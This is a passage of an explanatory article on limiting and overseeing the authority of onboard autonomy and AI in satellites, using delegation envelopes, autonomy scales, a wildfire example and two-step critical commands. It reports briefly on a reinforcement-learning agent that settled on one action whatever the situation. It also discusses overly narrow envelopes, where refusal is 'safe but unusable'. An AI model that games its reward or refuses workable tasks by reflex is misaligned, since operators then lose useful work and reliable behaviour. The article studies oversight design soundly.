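# Bounded delegation of authority to onboard AI in satellites

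## How satellites are commanded and what they decide for themselves

People operate a satellite by radio. The satellite or group of satellites is called the space segment, and the antennas, computers and staff on Earth are the ground segment. The ground sends telecommands, which are messages that each carry one or more instructions. The satellite sends back telemetry, which includes readings of its own temperatures, voltages and equipment settings, as well as the images or measurements it was built to collect. Both require the satellite to be in view of a ground antenna. In low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, each period in view, called a ground pass, lasts only minutes. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives eight ten-minute passes a day as typical. At that rate, nobody can reach the satellite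 for about 94% of the day, and the gaps between passes last nearly three hours if the passes are evenly spaced.

Operators therefore send most commands ahead of time. During a pass they load a schedule of time-tagged commands, and the onboard computer releases each one when its clock reaches the tagged time. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), the European standard on designing satellites that people can operate, also provides for commands that are released at a set position in the orbit. With a stored schedule, people make every decision before the satellite leaves view, so they have to rely on forecasts, which can be wrong. On the satellite that Chien and colleagues worked with, instruments quite often ran several seconds longer and filled more memory than planned.

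### Pointing, thrust and faults

Some control cannot wait for scheduled commands. A satellite's attitude, the direction it faces, drifts unless something corrects it. The attitude and orbit control system reads sensors such as star trackers and gyros, compares the measured direction with the intended one, and turns the satellite, usually with reaction wheels. When a wheel spins faster in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The system also fires thrusters to change the orbit. Small outside forces cause the wheels to gradually speed up, so the thrusters must occasionally fire to hold the satellite steady while the wheels slow down, which engineers call offloading.

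Under the standard, the satellite calculates and performs offloading by itself, but only "if authorised by ground". Operators can disable offloading by thruster, and they can order an offload at a time they choose so that a firing does not spoil an observation. The firings also change the orbit slightly, and ECSS requires that the change stay within what the mission's operations can accommodate. Software therefore already fires thrusters for a routine task without anyone approving each firing, under a permission that operators gave and can withdraw.

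Onboard software also watches for readings outside their limits and tries to fix faults at the lowest level it can, for instance by repeating a command or switching to a spare unit. Problems it cannot fix there pass to the next level up, and the top level is the operators on the ground. If a fault affects a function the whole spacecraft depends on, the satellite enters safe mode, a minimal state that keeps the radio link open and that it can hold for much longer than operators need to react. If it cannot reach safe mode, it falls back to a more basic survival mode, in which the link may be intermittent.

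ECSS lets software enter safe mode on its own but puts recovery under ground control. This makes sense because an unnecessary entry only interrupts work for hours or days, but the satellite could be lost if it leaves safe mode with the fault undiagnosed.

### Why operators hand over more than this

Many satellites have operated with only schedules, control loops and safe mode. Operators go beyond these mainly because of the limits of the radio link. For deep-space missions, ECSS gives ten days as the typical period of normal operation without ground contact, plus any time when the Sun interferes with the link. Even near Earth, Chien and colleagues put the turnaround for stored telemetry at about 24 hours, so decisions on the ground could be based on day-old data.

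The link also has limited bandwidth. The satellite's three instruments collected over 20 gigabits in a single observation, but a volcanic hot spot typically filled only 5 to 30 pixels of a 256-by-1,024-pixel image. Sending only those pixels, at the few wavelengths that mattered, could shrink the data a thousandfold or more. But the pixels have to be chosen before the image is sent, when people on the ground have not yet seen it.

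Some events, such as gamma-ray bursts, end before the next pass. Durrett's *Autonomy On Orbit*, an article in a magazine run by the space company Kratos, quotes John Horack of Ohio State University on these flashes, which nobody can predict. Horack helped to build NASA's Compton observatory, whose automated network alerted other spacecraft to a burst, and some of them turned their telescopes towards it without waiting for human instructions.

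Constellations would be difficult to staff even with perfect radio contact. Phillip Cunio of George Mason University, whom Durrett also quotes, borrows the term "fan out" from robotics for the number of machines that one operator can supervise. If each satellite needs its own operators, the wage bill grows with the fleet. If the satellites mostly run themselves, the company can hire just enough staff for the day when the most satellites need attention at once. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, also argues that growing constellations are becoming harder for people to manage.

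However, processors fit for space are several generations behind those on the ground, according to Cunio, and a satellite may lack the latest information available on Earth. The planning software that Chien and colleagues flew had about four million instructions per second available, while a desktop computer of the time could run two or three billion. Whether the satellite or the ground should decide depends on the decision, because the satellite has more recent information about itself and its target, while the ground has broader information and far more computing power.

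### Rules, planners and learned models

"Onboard AI" covers software of very different kinds, and they call for different sorts of trust.

A fixed rule ties a condition to a response, such as turning off an instrument that has stayed on past its limit. An engineer can read the rule and predict what it will do. Satellites have used such rules for decades, and most people would call them automation rather than AI.

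A planner takes a set of goals and its designers' model of the spacecraft's constraints, then searches for a set of activities that meets the goals within those constraints. CASPER, the planner in Chien and colleagues' experiment, drew up a draft plan and repaired it one conflict at a time. If two observations together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER might move or delete one of them. Planning a whole week in detail would have taken about 224 megabytes of working memory, but the software had 32, so CASPER planned only about six hours ahead in detail and the rest of the week in outline. People can inspect a planner's constraints, but they cannot list in advance every plan it may produce.

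Engineers build learned software by supplying examples or a score to maximise, and training sets the numbers inside the program. A learned classifier labels an image, for example as ice or water, while a learned controller issues the commands that turn the spacecraft. At least one such controller has now done this in orbit. Chien and colleagues trained classifiers and found that the best did at least as well as the ones that scientists had written by hand. Nobody can predict a learned program's behaviour by reading its numbers, as they could by reading a rule, so confidence has to come from testing and from limits outside the program.

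Language models are learned software too, trained on text to predict what comes next. They accept instructions in ordinary words and can reply with a plan or a command. This makes them flexible, but it also means a small change in wording can change the answer. A command that reads well may still break a power limit if nothing else checks it.

### Remote Agent and Earth Observing-1

According to *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000), the first automatic planner to work in interplanetary space ran in May 1999 on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. It was part of Remote Agent, which received goals for a period of time instead of a timed list of commands. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the planner turned goals into a plan, an executive broke the plan into commands and tracked their results, and a diagnosis program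 compared those results with a model of the spacecraft to identify what had failed. SpaceDaily reported at the time that when a fault occurred, Remote Agent would try a quick remedy, such as turning a camera off and on, then a new plan, and would wait for help from Earth if the problem was too serious.

The main run began on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent planned around a camera switch that appeared stuck (the team simulated all the planned failures), photographed asteroids for navigation and started the ion engine. By about seven the next morning, it was clear that the software had not ordered the engine to stop when it should have. Two threads of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a deadlock that had never occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger, and the team stopped the experiment with roughly 70% of its objectives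 met.

They had a repair ready within a day. The Deep Space 1 project declined to load it because it had not been tested enough, and instead let Remote Agent fly a new six-hour scenario that Friday with the known bug still in place. That run covered the remaining objectives. The 100% that Nayak and colleagues report is the share of objectives, fixed beforehand, that Remote Agent met over two short runs. It shows that goal-based control could work in flight, but it is not a measure of reliability, as the deadlock illustrates.

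The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, Chien and colleagues' project on NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite, ran much longer than Remote Agent, which had planned in flight but had done no science analysis of its own. The EO-1 software's authority grew in steps. In March 2003 it only detected clouds. By October it was taking a calibration image and sending it down unprompted, and from April 2004 it analysed images on board and used the results to order new ones. At a volcano such as Etna, the planner schedules an image and a detection program checks it for fresh lava. If the program finds lava, it triggers a new goal and the planner schedules another image. If it finds nothing, the image stays on board. The software ran on the satellite's second processor, and the ordinary flight software beneath it kept its own fault protection.

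### Two scales of autonomy

ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for mission execution, E1 to E4. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six, modeled on the car industry's levels of automated driving.

| Level | What the satellite does | What people on the ground do |
|---|---|---|
| ECSS E1 | Runs a few stored commands for its own safety | Control normal operations in real time |
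| ECSS E2 | Releases commands from a stored schedule | Write the schedule |
| ECSS E3 | Responds to events and runs onboard procedures | Define the events and procedures beforehand |
| ECSS E4 | Re-plans the mission to reach goals | Set the goals |
| Baker and Phillips 0 | Enters safe mode after an anomaly | Decide everything else |
| Baker and Phillips 1 | Reports on its own situation | Command it completely |
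| Baker and Phillips 2 | Forecasts risks and drafts responses | Start any action |
| Baker and Phillips 3 | Acts on faults and risks; drafts mission plans | Approve or refuse the mission plans |
| Baker and Phillips 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports | Monitor on a regular schedule |
| Baker and Phillips 5 | Sets its own mission parameters as well | Look in occasionally |

The two scales do not correspond level for level because they measure different things. The E levels describe whether commands come from a live operator, a clock, an event or a goal, while Baker and Phillips's levels describe who has the authority to decide. A satellite at E4 re-plans on board, but E4 does not specify whether anyone must approve the new plan before it runs, which is the difference between Baker and Phillips's Levels 3 and 4.

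In automation, a person *in the loop* approves each action before it happens, while a person *on the loop* supervises as the system acts and can intervene. Level 3 uses both arrangements, since the satellite needs approval for its mission plans but not for its responses to faults.

For satellites, the phrase "on the loop" can overstate how much control the supervisor has. Remote Agent's team was fully on the loop. They watched around the clock, saw that the engine was still running and stopped the software. But a supervisor who has ten minutes of contact every three hours will often learn of an action only after it is over. This matters little for a photograph, but it matters more for a thruster firing that begins and ends between passes, which the supervisor can only review afterward. Putting the person in the loop means that the satellite's proposal has to wait for a pass, and by then the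 flood or eruption may have moved on.

Neither scale shows that software can have different levels of authority over different functions. Baker and Phillips assign one level to the whole spacecraft, including its instruments and the platform that carries them. But a wildfire satellite's software might choose every image and not be allowed to use the thrusters. It would be at Level 4 for images and Level 0 for orbit changes, and an average of 2 would be wrong for both.

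On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent could start the ion engine, but the project wanted only about 12 hours of thrust, to keep the probe on course for an asteroid that July. The project also did not want Remote Agent to switch off the camera, because it feared the effect on temperatures. These limits came from the state of the spacecraft at the time, and no one could have guessed them from a level of autonomy.

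Baker and Phillips wrote their levels for lawmakers, officials and the public, and concede that the scale gives "little help to designers or builders". For an engineer, the E levels in the ECSS standard are less useful than its separate requirement that the ground must be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually.

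## What a delegation envelope contains

A delegation envelope is the set of actions that an onboard system may take without asking, which people write down before the system acts. It can set limits that many decisions need and that an on/off switch for each function cannot express, such as Remote Agent's limit of about 12 hours of thrust. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), which describes a programme for satellites with learned controllers, includes this idea in its definition of an autonomous system, which pursues goals "within delegated and bounded authority". Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that accountable people must set such bounds in advance, and that the software works within them but does not write them.

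### Six fields

No space standard appears to prescribe a format for an envelope, but six fields cover what operators have to decide. The *target* is what an action is aimed at, such as a place on Earth, another spacecraft, a data file or a part of the satellite itself. The *action class* is a group of actions that operators permit or refuse together, such as repointing a camera. The *change limit* caps how much an action or series of actions may change the mission state, which is the satellite's orbit, attitude, propellant, power, temperature, equipment settings and stored data.

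The *validity window* is the period in which the satellite can use the permission, which then lapses. The *information condition* sets out what the satellite must know and how recent and accurate that information must be. The *ground-authority trigger* is a condition that transfers the decision from the onboard system to people on the ground. The satellite may act only if a request satisfies the other five fields and the trigger has not fired.

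Parts of the envelope are established practice. ECSS requires onboard autonomy to use only valid readings, because a gyro produces random numbers when its power is off and a switched-off unit may still show its last value. Other parts have parallels outside space. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes a scenario in which a commander sends a robot vehicle to carry an injured soldier and tells it to report back if a detour adds more than 5% to the expected travel time. That instruction contains both a change limit and a trigger. Putting all six fields in a single record is a proposal, and no space agency is known to require it.

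### A wildfire record

An imaging satellite at 550 km might have one camera fixed to its body, so the whole satellite has to turn to point it. The satellite tilts 45 degrees forward on a schedule sent from the ground and takes a quick picture of the land ahead. If its software finds a hot spot, the satellite can tilt back and take a proper image as it passes over.

*Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique for a small satellite launched in March 2024. Looking 45 degrees ahead gives the satellite about 74 seconds before it passes over what it sees from an altitude of 500 km, and about 83 seconds from 550 km. The researchers wrote before the technique had flown and planned to look for wildfires as well as clouds. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025)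 reports that by July 2025 the satellite had demonstrated the technique in orbit for avoiding clouds.

The record below is invented, as are its numbers.

| Field | Setting for the wildfire camera |
|---|---|
| Target | A suspected fire in mainland Portugal, except at places on an exclusion list |
| Action class | Turn with the reaction wheels and take one image; no thrusters |
| Change limit | At most 25 degrees from straight down, 1% of battery charge and 400 megabytes of storage; back on schedule within four minutes |
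| Validity window | 1 July to 30 September, in daylight |
| Information condition | Look-ahead picture under 60 seconds old; detector score of at least 0.80; battery at 60% or more, read within the last 10 seconds |
| Ground-authority trigger | Refer to the ground if the turn would displace a scheduled image |

The battery condition resembles rules that researchers already use. One of the simpler planners in *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) uses the battery's charge and whatever lies beneath the instrument to decide whether to take an image.

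In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) give three responses to a request: act if it is inside the envelope, ask if it is at the boundary, and escalate or abstain if it is outside.

On 14 August, the software finds a hot spot in central Portugal with a score of 0.91. The picture is 20 seconds old, the battery is at 74%, the turn would point the camera 12 degrees from straight down, and the next scheduled image is due in six minutes. The request passes on every field, so the satellite turns, takes the image and returns to its schedule.

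Now suppose the same hot spot appears when an image of a reservoir is due in two minutes. The request is within all the limits, but the turn would displace the reservoir image, so the satellite has to ask the operators first. The ground may be out of reach for hours and the satellite will pass over the fire in 83 seconds, so in practice asking means missing the shot. The satellite photographs the reservoir and puts the look-ahead picture of the hot spot at the front of the queue for the next pass, and the operators can approve a turn on a later orbit. Having to ask is a much bigger drawback here than in Armesto and Kolb's own example, a travel agent that can hold a fare while it waits for an answer.

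On another day, the detector gives a score of 0.97, higher than before, but the fire lies 31 degrees from straight down. The satellite can turn that far, since it tilts 45 degrees for every look ahead. It still does not turn, because one failed field is enough to rule the turn out, and it reports the location at the next pass. An operator on duty could have approved the turn that displaced the reservoir. To photograph this fire, someone must either command the turn from the ground or change the record.

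Because time is short and turning is one of the slowest steps, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that the satellite could begin to turn back before it has finished analysing the picture. The record above does not permit this, because the information condition has not yet been met. To gain the extra seconds, operators would need to add a separate permission, with its own limits, to return to a straight-down view. They would keep the detector score as a condition for any sideways turn and for the image.

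### Ability, permission and answerability

The 31-degree fire illustrates the difference between what the satellite can do and what it may do. The ECSS standard uses "can" for an ability and "may" for a permission. According to *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, capability belongs to the system, while permission depends on where people use it and how they oversee it. For example, a robot that can run a warehouse alone does not automatically have permission to work alone in a care home.

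On a satellite, permission can depend on who sends the command. Under ECSS standards, the satellite must block forbidden mode changes, but the ground must be able to force them in exceptional circumstances, such as shutting the satellite down at the end of its life. The hardware can make these changes in both cases. ECSS also requires each telecommand packet to identify its source, and it counts commands from a stored schedule as coming from the ground, even though the onboard clock releases them.

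A high detector score also does not authorize an action. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce documents, images and software, warns that a model may be certain about a decision it is not authorized to make. The score of 0.97 was good evidence of a fire, but it did not change how far the satellite was allowed to turn.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) also distinguishes authorization, which is the result of applying a rule to a request, from approval, which is someone's agreement to that particular request. The wildfire record authorizes turns in general, and an operator who agrees to give up the reservoir image approves one turn. Approval does not guarantee that the action will still be permitted later. If the battery has fallen to 55% by the time the satellite reaches the fire, the satellite should refuse to turn despite the operator's approval.

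Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that the person who sets an agent's rules owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They are to blame only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the mechanism failed to follow reasonable rules, its provider must answer for the harm. Both parties can be fully answerable for the same harm.

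Suppose the satellite turns to a hot spot exactly as the record allows, and a customer later complains that it used up storage needed for flood images. The people who signed the record would have to explain why the limit was 400 megabytes. If the software had used 800 megabytes, its supplier would also have to explain why it exceeded the limit.

An article in The Space Review notes that logs record what happened but rarely under what authority. A delegation record should therefore carry a version number and its owner's name, and the satellite should log the version with every action so that each action can be linked to a permission. The satellite does not test requests against the owner's name, so the name does not count as a seventh field.

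### The envelope as a set of actions

Armesto and Kolb express all this mathematically. Their paper is conceptual, covers AI agents in general and reports no new experiments. Both are executives at a software company that develops related systems. They define an action as a combination of an operation, its object, its content, the actor, the tool and the time. Drafting a message and sending it are therefore different actions, as are photographing a fire in June and photographing it in July.

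An action has to pass four tests. The semantic test, σ, asks whether the action fits the task that people meant. The evidentiary test, ε, checks that it rests on admissible and current information. The procedural test, π, concerns the method, and the institutional test, ι, concerns the actor's authority. The envelope at time *t* is

$$D_t = \{a \in A_t : a \text{ passes } \sigma_t,\ \epsilon_t,\ \pi_t \text{ and } \iota_t\}$$

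where $A_t$ contains every available action. In other words, take everything the system could do and remove whatever fails any test.

The six satellite fields do the same work, although they do not pair off neatly with the four tests. The information condition is the evidentiary test. The target and action class define the task, and the action class also rules out methods such as firing thrusters. The change limit and validity window mostly express authority, and Armesto and Kolb likewise put the travel agent's cap on extra fare in the institutional test. With one letter for each field, the satellite version is

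$$D_t = \{a \in A_t : T(a) \land C(a) \land L(a) \land W(a) \land I(a) \land \neg G(a)\}$$

where ∧ means "and", T is the target, C the action class, L the change limit, W the validity window and I the information condition, and ¬G means that no ground-authority trigger applies. A set has only an inside and an outside, so the boundary needs its own rule. A convenient one for a satellite is that a request lies at the boundary if it passes the first five tests and only the trigger stands in its way.

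*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) proposes a similar check for CubeSats, which are small satellites built from standard cubes. A neural network suggests an action, and a verifier lets the command through only if every constraint holds. After a minor violation, the verifier substitutes a safe default action and queues a message to the ground. After a serious one, it cancels the command and may put the satellite into safe mode. (The onboard filters that do such work in flight come later.)

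#### When the tests are uncertain

Software often cannot be sure that a test is satisfied. A hot spot may appear to lie one kilometre inside the Portuguese border when the satellite can locate it only to within three. Armesto and Kolb therefore offer a second version of the envelope, in which an action is inside if

$$\Pr[a \in D_t \mid h_t, K_t] \geq \alpha(R(a))$$

The left side is the probability that the action passes all four tests, given the history so far, $h_t$, and the written rules, $K_t$. *R(a)* scores the action's severity. The threshold α never falls as severity rises, so a more severe action must be at least as likely to pass every test as a less severe one. Operators need a ranking of actions by severity before they can set α.

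Because the probability covers all the tests together, small doubts about each one add up. If each of six tests has a 98% chance of being satisfied and the chances are independent, the probability of satisfying all six is 0.98 to the sixth power, or about 89%. That would meet a threshold of 85% for a photograph but not one of 99% for a thruster firing. The chances may not be independent, however, since a single error in the satellite's estimate of its attitude can cause errors in both the estimated location of the fire and the size of the turn.

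The probability in the formula is the chance that the rules permit the picture, not the chance that there is a fire. A well-calibrated detector score of 0.80 means an 80% chance of fire, which may be enough reason to take a picture. In the wildfire record, the evidence test is whether the score reaches 0.80, and the software can check that with near certainty.

#### Tightening the tests

The first of Armesto and Kolb's two propositions is that strengthening the tests never enlarges the envelope, provided that the set of available actions stays fixed. If every new test is at least as strict as the one it replaces, any action that passes the new tests would also have passed the old ones. For example, raising the battery minimum from 60% to 70% may exclude some turns but cannot permit new ones. Operators can therefore tighten a limit in flight without checking whether the change permits a new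 action.

Suppose a software update adds a second camera mode and raises the battery minimum. The tests are stricter, but the satellite may now be able to do something it could not do before, so the condition about available actions is not met and the proposition does not apply. It also does not apply if operators raise the battery minimum but add Spain to the permitted region. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats such a change as neither an expansion nor a contraction, because it narrows authority in one respect and broadens it in another. The proposition also does not show that a smaller envelope is safer, because the removed action might be one that protects the satellite.

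#### Sequences of permitted actions

Armesto and Kolb's other proposition is that permission for each step does not imply permission for the whole sequence. The sequence must also pass its own test, which they call *G* (unrelated to the trigger above) and which covers matters such as the order of steps, the total risk and who carries out each step. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment.

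On the wildfire satellite, one turn uses at most 1% of the battery, but a dozen turns in one orbit could leave too little charge for the night side. A limit on the running total of charge used can prevent this. The envelope can also restrict the order of actions. Operators might let the software open a camera's cover, and let it turn the satellite towards the Sun to charge, but forbid it from turning towards the Sun while the cover is open.

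A series of decisions can cause harm that no single decision reveals. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that has a good reason for declining each meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. Likewise, each turn towards a fire might be sensible, yet over time the satellite may survey too little of the farmland it was also supposed to cover. The wildfire record protects scheduled images, but if the survey relies on spare time between them, someone has to review the whole season to notice the shortfall.

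Armesto and Kolb point out that a supervisor may also approve a whole workflow containing steps that would be forbidden on their own. For example, ground staff could approve a calibration run that includes a 40-degree turn, which the satellite could make only as part of that run.

### What no list foresees

The main objection to an envelope is that nobody can write down every situation a satellite will meet. Baum and colleagues accept this and argue that a fact that supports an action in one case may count against it in another, which would make a complete set of rules impossible. In their example, an AI secretary may decline unsolicited requests from journalists, which seems sensible except when the journalist is an old collaborator.

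One option is to deny every consequential action that the envelope does not explicitly permit, as Shajari's system does. Operators then need to foresee only the situations in which they want the software to act. The wildfire software, for example, could not make an unlisted thruster burn to bring the satellite closer to a fire, even if operators had never considered such a burn. Shajari tested the approach with a trading program and a simulated broker, which is little evidence about spacecraft, but the same logic applies in any setting.

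However, this rule does not help when a permitted action turns out badly in circumstances nobody anticipated. If a refinery in Portugal burns off gas and the detector misclassifies the flame as a wildfire, the satellite could photograph the refinery on every suitable pass without breaking any limit. Similarly, if a reaction wheel is wearing out and each turn of the satellite makes it worse, the satellite would keep turning because the record contains no condition on the wheels.

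Baum and colleagues recommend treating the rules as a draft. People review many of the agent's actions, find what the rules missed and revise them. They also set triggers for unfamiliar conditions. After the satellite had photographed the refinery for a week, operators would add it to the exclusion list. This works well for errors that a mission can tolerate a few times.

If a wheel is failing, the permission should shrink before anyone reviews the log. Dykstra argues that delegated authority should narrow as the evidence behind it weakens. Shajari's system reduces an agent's authority when that evidence no longer applies to current conditions, even if the agent has not changed. If the tests that justified these turns assumed healthy wheels, a rise in wheel friction could suspend the permission. But someone has to write down that assumption and choose a measurement that would reveal a problem.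 The objection still has some force, because people can forget an assumption as easily as a rule.

### When refusal is dangerous

If the satellite refuses to photograph a fire, the operators lose a photograph and firefighters may lose an early warning. Refusing other actions can lead to the loss of the satellite, because it keeps moving, heating or cooling, and drawing power while it waits for an answer.

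Armesto and Kolb use the word "overclosure" for an envelope that is too narrow for the policy and the risk. They suggest measuring how often a system refers cases it could have handled, as well as how often it acts without authority. They call referring every case to people "safe but unusable". For a satellite, it may not even be safe, because the satellite may be least able to ask for help when it most needs it. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for future space missions, notes that the communication rate drops substantially during faults, as it did on the Galileo and Deep Space 1 probes.

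The probabilistic envelope does not account for this, because its threshold depends on the severity of the action and leaves out the severity of doing nothing. Suppose that acting when there is no need costs *x*, and failing to act when there is a need costs *y*. If the probability of a need is *p*, acting has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{x}{x+y}$$

If a mistaken action costs nine times as much as a missed one, the satellite should wait until it is 90% sure. If the costs are reversed, it should act once it is just over 10% sure. A heater that may be overheating a battery is plausibly the second case, since switching the heater off for an hour does little harm and a ruined battery could end the mission.

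This does not justify letting the software widen its own authority in an emergency, because operators can estimate the possible harm beforehand and write protective actions into the envelope, with a lower standard of evidence than they require for optional ones. They also need to choose a default action for each kind of refusal, which the satellite takes while it waits for an answer or if none comes. When the satellite refuses to turn towards a fire, it can carry on with its schedule. If it is losing power and no listed action applies, carrying on could mean losing the satellite, so the default should be safe mode.

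## Which targets and actions can be delegated

Operators need to decide on the target and the action class together, because the more harm an action can do, the more exactly they need to specify its target. They might let software photograph anything that looks like a ship, but it would be reckless to give it that much freedom in choosing a satellite to dock with.

### Naming a target

In the strictest method, operators give the software a fixed list of targets, such as a volcano's coordinates or the number of a data file, and the software decides only when to act. Operators can instead set a bounded region or a catalogue, such as the North Sea or a table of known asteroids, and let the software choose anything within it. Or they can give a description, such as "a tanker trailing oil", and let the software work out which objects fit.

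The risk of mistaken identity is usually lowest with a list of targets, higher with a region or catalogue, and highest with a description, because each leaves more of the identification to the software. A listed volcano doesn't move, so the satellite needs only its own position and the direction its camera is pointing, although someone may still enter the wrong coordinates. When the software picks a moving object from a region or catalogue, it can confuse one entry with its neighbour or choose something just outside the boundary. With a description, it can also mistake one kind of thing for another. However, a well-tested description could cause fewer mistakes than an outdated list.

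How often a description misleads depends partly on how rare the target is. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of tankers and mistakes 1% of other vessels for tankers. In a shipping lane with 2,000 vessels, 100 of them tankers, it would flag 95 tankers and 19 other vessels, so 83% of its matches would be right. On a fishing ground with 2,000 vessels, only five of them tankers, the same detector would flag about five tankers and 20 other vessels, so only about 19% of its matches would be right. Operators should therefore limit a description to a region where they know roughly how common the target is, as in the wildfire record, which limited its hot-spot detector to mainland Portugal.

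A command can name a physical unit on the satellite, such as star tracker B, or a role, such as whichever star tracker is in use. ECSS requires both kinds. A command that names a role still works after the satellite switches to a spare, so operators do not have to rewrite the stored schedule. But a different unit may hold that role by the time the command is due. Operators who want to restart one suspect star tracker should therefore name the unit.

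### A kind of object and one particular object

Software can recognise a tanker by features that tankers share, but to find the one a coastguard has reported, it needs something that distinguishes that ship from the others. If there were 100 tankers in the shipping lane, even a perfect tanker detector would leave 100 candidates, and a random pick would be right 1% of the time. The detector might give every candidate a score of 0.99, because the score measures only confidence that the object is a tanker. Other evidence has to narrow the choice. For example, if only two of the tankers could have reached the reported position in time, a random pick between them would be right half the time.

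Companies build constellations from many copies of one design, so a camera may not be able to distinguish a failed satellite from a working one of the same model. The object's orbit is better evidence, because the software can compare it with the orbit predicted for the intended target. That prediction becomes unreliable if the target has manoeuvred since the last update, so a satellite that is about to move close to another object should have a second, independent means of identifying it.

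A weak identification is acceptable when a mistake would do little harm. The network that turned telescopes towards gamma-ray bursts, for example, had to rely on a description. John Horack told Durrett that a mission can tolerate a false positive when it turns a telescope, but that it would be "a whole different story" if a satellite advised military action.

### Dividing actions into classes

The easiest way to divide actions is by equipment, with separate classes for the camera, reaction wheels and thrusters. An onboard check can enforce these classes because each command names the equipment it controls. But the same thrusters can offload the wheels or move the satellite to a new orbit, and operators may want to permit only the first use. If they divide actions by purpose alone, the check has to rely on the purpose the software reports. A class such as "fire these thrusters for wheel offloading,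 using the standard procedure" combines equipment and purpose in a form that the satellite can check.

The design of individual commands also affects how well the classes work. ECSS requires each telecommand to perform one function. A single command may not put a battery on trickle charge and switch on a heater, for example, unless the two operations always belong together. ECSS also rules out flip-flop commands, which turn a device on if it is off and off if it is on. Operators who permitted such a command would need to know the device's state to tell whether they had permitted turning it on or off.

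There is a large loophole, however, because starting a stored schedule counts as a single function no matter how many commands the schedule contains. ECSS also requires that onboard control procedures, which are command programs the ground can load, be able to send any command the ground can. General permission to start procedures could therefore let the software send almost any command. Operators should name the procedures the software may start and the tested version of each.

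### Tested procedures and direct control

*Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes an agent that chooses among three macro actions for a small satellite called LIME. A macro action is a high-level command that the flight software expands into a series of steps. "Drift" cancels any queued tasks, "Charge" turns the solar panels towards the Sun, and "Desaturate" turns the satellite to a suitable attitude and offloads its reaction wheels. If the agent chose Charge, the flight software would set a rotation rate, determine the satellite's attitude, find the Sun with a sensor and make the turn. Whitney and Melville trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results.

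An agent with direct control would instead set the torque of each wheel at every step. If each of three wheels had 100 possible settings, the agent would choose among a million combinations each time, compared with three macro actions. Engineers can test three macro actions from many starting conditions, but they cannot test every sequence of wheel torques, so permission for direct control has to depend much more on limits that the satellite enforces in flight. Macro actions also make logs easier to interpret, because an operator who reads "Charge" knows what the satellite was meant to be doing.

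Direct control might turn the satellite more efficiently or compensate for a failed wheel in a way that no procedure covers. ECSS requires the ground to be able to command every actuator individually, so people can still do this when the software has only macro actions. Whitney and Melville did not measure how the two kinds of permission compare. The case for starting with macro actions is that people can test and understand them more easily.

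But a well-tested action can still be the wrong choice. Whitney and Melville rewarded their agent for keeping a simulated satellite working over six-month periods, then checked its choices in obvious situations, such as a nearly empty battery. At first the choices looked random. After the researchers made the simulation harder by reducing the battery capacity and the wheels' maximum speed, the agent consistently chose Drift, whatever the situation. If a real satellite did this with a low battery and its panels facing away from the Sun, it could be lost even though Drift had worked as designed. A short list of permitted actions limits the harm software can do by acting, but operators still need a rule that makes the satellite charge when the agent fails to.

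The agent ran aboard LIME in an isolated program without authority to send commands. After launch, the team found that some telemetry, such as wheel speeds, was reaching the agent in the wrong columns, but the agent could not send commands based on the misplaced readings. Whitney and Melville propose that people approve each action at first and later preapprove types of action. They had not yet tried either.

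Their work also shows why operators should check how a satellite carries out a macro action, since the same permission can have quite different consequences on two satellites. In the simulation, Desaturate used thrusters. LIME has no conventional thrusters and instead uses magnetorquers, which are coils that push against Earth's magnetic field, but the team could not get these working in the simulation. With thrusters, the action uses propellant and may alter the orbit, while with magnetorquers it needs only electricity.

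### Arming and firing

Spacecraft standards single out some commands for special handling. ECSS calls a function mission-critical if performing it wrongly, or at the wrong time, can permanently degrade the mission. "Permanently" means that neither the main equipment nor any spare can do the job for the rest of the satellite's life. A critical telecommand activates a mission-critical function.

ECSS requires at least two separate command actions for these functions. For example, one command arms a pyrotechnic device, a small explosive charge that can release a folded antenna, and another fires it. A stray firing command therefore has no effect by itself. When operators load critical settings into the hardware, a separate execute command lets them check the values before the settings take effect.

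Under NASA's SWE-134, a requirement for safety-critical and mission-critical software, no single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard. The software must check that the necessary conditions hold before it executes a safety-critical command, and it must reject out-of-sequence commands if executing them in that order could cause a hazard.

Critical commands also have to work when people need them. The software failures listed in a Department of Defense (2023) text include functions that never run when commanded, as well as functions performed at the wrong time and irreversible actions that contribute to a hazard. ECSS requires each critical command to have a backup that reaches the same equipment by a separate route.

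Two-step commands protect well against a corrupted message or an operator's slip, but much less against a bad decision by software that is allowed to send both commands. An onboard program could arm a device and fire it a second later because of the same faulty sensor reading. Operators can avoid this by letting the software send only one of the two commands. For example, people could arm the device during a pass and let the software fire it only under agreed conditions before the arming lapses. If the event can wait for another pass, the software could arm the device and people could send the command to fire.

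Designers can also leave out a dangerous command so that software cannot misuse it. For mission-critical power controls, ECSS requires a command that switches to the backup path and prohibits one that switches the function off.

### Four questions for ranking actions

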